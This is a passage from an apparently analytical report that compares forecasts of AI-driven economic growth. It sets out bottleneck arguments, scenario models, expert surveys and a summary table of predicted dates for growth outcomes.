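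The difference between the two versions comes from how quickly machines improve, and the evidence for that is weak. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks businesses had automated in each decade, and they call this their "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the gap for American business shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1.

Some critics think the whole approach underestimates AI. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor responds to a talk in which Jones's fastest scenario had growth reaching 13 per cent by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 per cent by then, mainly because they think automation will come sooner than Jones allows. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously economists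 take production bottlenecks.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. The output multiples for different shares of automated work support him if the elasticity is low. At 0.3, going from 90 to 99 per cent automation multiplies output by as much as the first 90 per cent did. A long period of modest growth would therefore be weak evidence against an eventual boom.

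Moll and Imas are optimistic about what AI will be able to do but still expect moderate growth. In September 2026, Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, argued that growth above 10 per cent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and that 4 to 5 per cent is a more reasonable baseline. Double-digit growth, in their view, requires all of the following:

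- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI has automated, instead of on things that still need human work or scarce materials.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research and development, and technology advances explosively.

The second requirement is the demand side of the weak-link problem. Imas told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, that services might stay scarce if customers value having a person involved. If customers spend most of their extra income on such services as they grow richer, output can grow only as fast as workers can provide them.

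Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about the level of output before its growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 per cent a year, which would already be exceptional for a rich country, while growth of 16.6 per cent a year would make it ten times as large over the same period. They have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033.

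Double-digit growth may be more likely than a list of five conditions suggests, because the conditions are connected. AI able to automate research would probably also speed up automation elsewhere. The fifth condition may not be necessary, since Trammell and Korinek's models produce very rapid growth from automated production alone. But that result requires robots that can build factories, mines and more robots, which even widespread office automation would not supply. The first two conditions are therefore the hardest to bypass, and they are enough to make double-digit growth by 2040 doubtful.

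Economic data show little sign of a boom so far. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve American indicators and in mid-2026 found no decisive evidence of a takeoff. Growth in output and productivity was close to normal. Only capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets showed strong evidence of one, and both were continuing trends that began long before the AI boom.

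Interest rates could give an earlier warning, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. Long-term real rates were high but within their historical range, which does not rule out much. At a middling level of risk aversion, the Wachters' singularity scenario raises the risk-free rate by only about half a percentage point, and the moderate scenario by 0.2 points.

### Scenarios for 2030

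*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic's research institute, sets out three paths for the American economy from 2026 to 2030. In its model, AI takes over or assists with cognitive tasks, displaced workers look for jobs elsewhere, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5.

| Scenario | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI |
|---|---|
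| Modest | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | 32% higher |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP growth reaches 15 per cent a year. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Korinek and his colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The scenarios stop at 2030 largely because the model leaves out rapid advances in robotics, which could matter much more after that.

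The scenarios also give little indication of how much capacity a boom would need. In the model, computing equipment and other machinery are a single kind of capital, so each path begins with an assumption about what AI can do and how widely people use it. Automated research raises labour productivity by well under 1 per cent by 2030 even in the extreme scenario, because research still depends on physical tasks. Korinek also worked on the study by Davidson and colleagues that produces a singularity within six years. According to the later paper, its own model leaves out some of the feedback behind that result and probably understates the effect of automated research.

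To see which path the public expects, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do, how widely people would use it and how much more productive it would make them. With the median answers as inputs, the model produces roughly the substantial scenario.

### What economists and forecasters expect

People give lower growth forecasts when researchers ask for them directly. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with excellent track records and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected American GDP to grow by 2.5 per cent a year. That is above the 2.0 per cent typical of official and private medium-term forecasts, but far from a boom. The substantial scenario would add about 1.5 to 2 percentage points a year,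 so the two surveys of the public are hard to reconcile. Many people seem to expect capable AI without concluding that the economy will grow much faster.

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which summarises the same study, 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 top forecasters and 401 members of the public took part. Each gave forecasts for 2030 and 2050, first without assuming a particular rate of AI progress, and then assuming slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory. The scenarios described what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as people, and respondents had to judge how quickly businesses would adopt it.

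Economists gave the rapid case a 14 per cent chance on average, and the moderate case 47 per cent. If progress was rapid, their median forecast was growth of 3.5 per cent a year in 2050, compared with 2.5 per cent overall. Experts as a whole expected around 4 per cent. At 3.5 per cent, GDP would reach $54.7 trillion in 2050 instead of $43.7 trillion. The economists' 80 per cent range for the rapid case ran from 1 to 7 per cent. Taken at face value, this leaves a 10 per cent chance of growth above 7 per cent in that case. Because the rapid case has only a 14 per cent chance itself, it adds just 1.4 percentage points to the overall chance of such growth.

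Their reasons included slow adoption, an ageing population, political instability and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has. Japan's output per person grew about tenfold from 1945 to 1970, or 9.6 per cent a year, but the country was rebuilding after a war and could adopt technology that other countries already had.

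AI has advanced considerably since the survey closed. In the survey's slow scenario, AI could complete half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. METR's 27-hour figure for the best public models already exceeds that, although test tasks are tidier than paying customers' projects. Respondents would presumably now give faster progress a higher probability. But Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they held different views on how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less because of when they expected it to arrive. Even assuming rapid progress, the economists' median forecast was only 3.5 per cent growth.

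A forecast of 3.5 per cent is hard to reconcile with the rapid case as described. If robots could do factory and household work anywhere as cheaply as people, many of the usual weak links would disappear. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two camps may disagree because of their starting beliefs rather than their views about AI. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour.

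### When a boom arrives in the Wachters' model

In the Wachters' model, each year after 2030 has a 4 per cent chance of a boom, so the average wait is 25 years (1 / 0.04), until 2055. The chance of at least one boom is about one in three by 2040 (1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34) and reaches 50 per cent by 2047.

Whether a rare boom in the AI sector becomes a productivity boom for the whole economy depends on how large the sector already is. The boom multiplies AI output by about 2.7 once companies have installed enough equipment. If AI produces 8 per cent of output beforehand, GDP rises by about 14 per cent. GDP rises by 32 per cent if AI's share is 19 per cent, as in the transformative scenario, and by 65 per cent if it is 39 per cent, as in the singularity scenario. Growth then returns to normal until another boom.

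Wachter and Wachter also calculate when AI output would pass $10 trillion a year. They chose that figure in light of SpaceX's share-offering documents, which describe a potential AI market of $26.5 trillion. On the model's average path, AI output passes $10 trillion in about 2030 if two further booms have arrived by then, in 2039 if only one has, and in 2054 if none has. The corresponding dates for $30 trillion are about 2040, 2055 and 2071.

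As with the four-terawatt dates, a few histories with many booms make the average earlier. The transformative scenario needs one more boom to pass $10 trillion, which puts its median date at about 2047, and the moderate scenario needs two, which puts its median date at about 2072.

Growth is modest for most of the period after 2030. On average, AI raises GDP by 30 per cent by 2050 in the moderate scenario and by 231 per cent in the singularity scenario. From 2030 onwards, AI's contribution is about 1 per cent a year in the first scenario and 3.8 per cent in the second, excluding growth in the rest of the economy.

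Some AI executives expect far more. Dario Amodei has described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and in 2026 suggested it might exist by about 2028. Wachter and Wachter interpret this as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total. Their model would need about three more rare booms to produce that much, one more than in the singularity scenario. In May 2026 Elon Musk forecast that the economy would double in five or six years, which requires growth of 12 to 15 per cent a year.

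### Whether a boom needs a decade above 25 per cent

A productivity boom does not require a decade of capacity growth above 25 per cent a year, and such growth would not guarantee one. In the transformative scenario, one rare boom would raise GDP by 32 per cent. Spread over ten years, that adds 2.8 points a year to growth, enough to raise a 2 per cent growth rate to almost 5 per cent. Capacity would grow only about 10 per cent a year over the same period. A boom could also come before 2031, as in Anthropic's extreme scenario, or result mainly from better algorithms and wider use of existing equipment.

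Capacity growth does not produce a boom if the extra equipment stands idle or does more of what is already cheap. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a starting share of 8 per cent, ten years of 25 per cent capacity growth add only 0.7 percentage points a year to GDP growth. The American information technology boom of the late 1990s raised productivity growth by only about 0.6 percentage points, in a period when Hilbert and López found computing capacity growing by 58 per cent a year.

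Explosive economic growth, by contrast, would probably come with capacity growth above 25 per cent a year. If world output grew by 30 per cent a year, and the share of it that companies spent on AI equipment and the cost per gigawatt both stayed constant, capacity would eventually grow by 30 per cent a year too. Much of the capacity growth would then be a result of the boom.

The table lists the dates for different economic outcomes, with the assumption that does most to determine each.

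| Source | Outcome | Date | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potlogea and Ho, default GATE path | World growth of 23%, which they consider extremely unlikely | 2027 | The world invests about a quarter of its output in AI from 2025 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | US growth of 15% | 2030 | AI does almost half of today's cognitive work |
| Wachter and Wachter | AI output above $10 trillion a year | 2030, 2039 or 2054 | Two, one or no further rare booms by 2030 |
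| Musk | Economy twice its 2026 size | 2031–32 | AI exceeds the sum of human intelligence within five years |
| Davidson and colleagues | Growth accelerates without limit | By 2034, if automation is in place by the end of 2028 | AI fully automates software research and 5% of research elsewhere |
| Cunningham, on GATE's default path | World growth of 30% | 2035 | More computing power steadily automates more tasks |
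| Moll and Imas | Growth of 4–5% | Next 10–15 years | At least one condition for double-digit growth fails |
| Bayesian Investor | Growth of at least 30% | 2040 | Automation comes much sooner than Jones expects |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast version | Growth near 10%, then infinite incomes | 2040, then just before 2060 | All machines improve as fast as computers, and no essential task needs people for ever |
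| Goldman Sachs's historical pattern | Start of a productivity boom | About 2042 | Adoption takes 20 years from the release of ChatGPT |
| Wachter and Wachter | Next rare boom after 2030 | 2047 (median) or 2055 (mean) | A 4% chance each year, inferred from share prices |
| Karger and colleagues, economists | Growth of 2.5%, or 3.5% with rapid AI progress | 2050 | Adoption lags and bottlenecks persist |
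| Jones and Tonetti, historical version | Growth of 2.5% | 2075 | Automation continues at its past pace |
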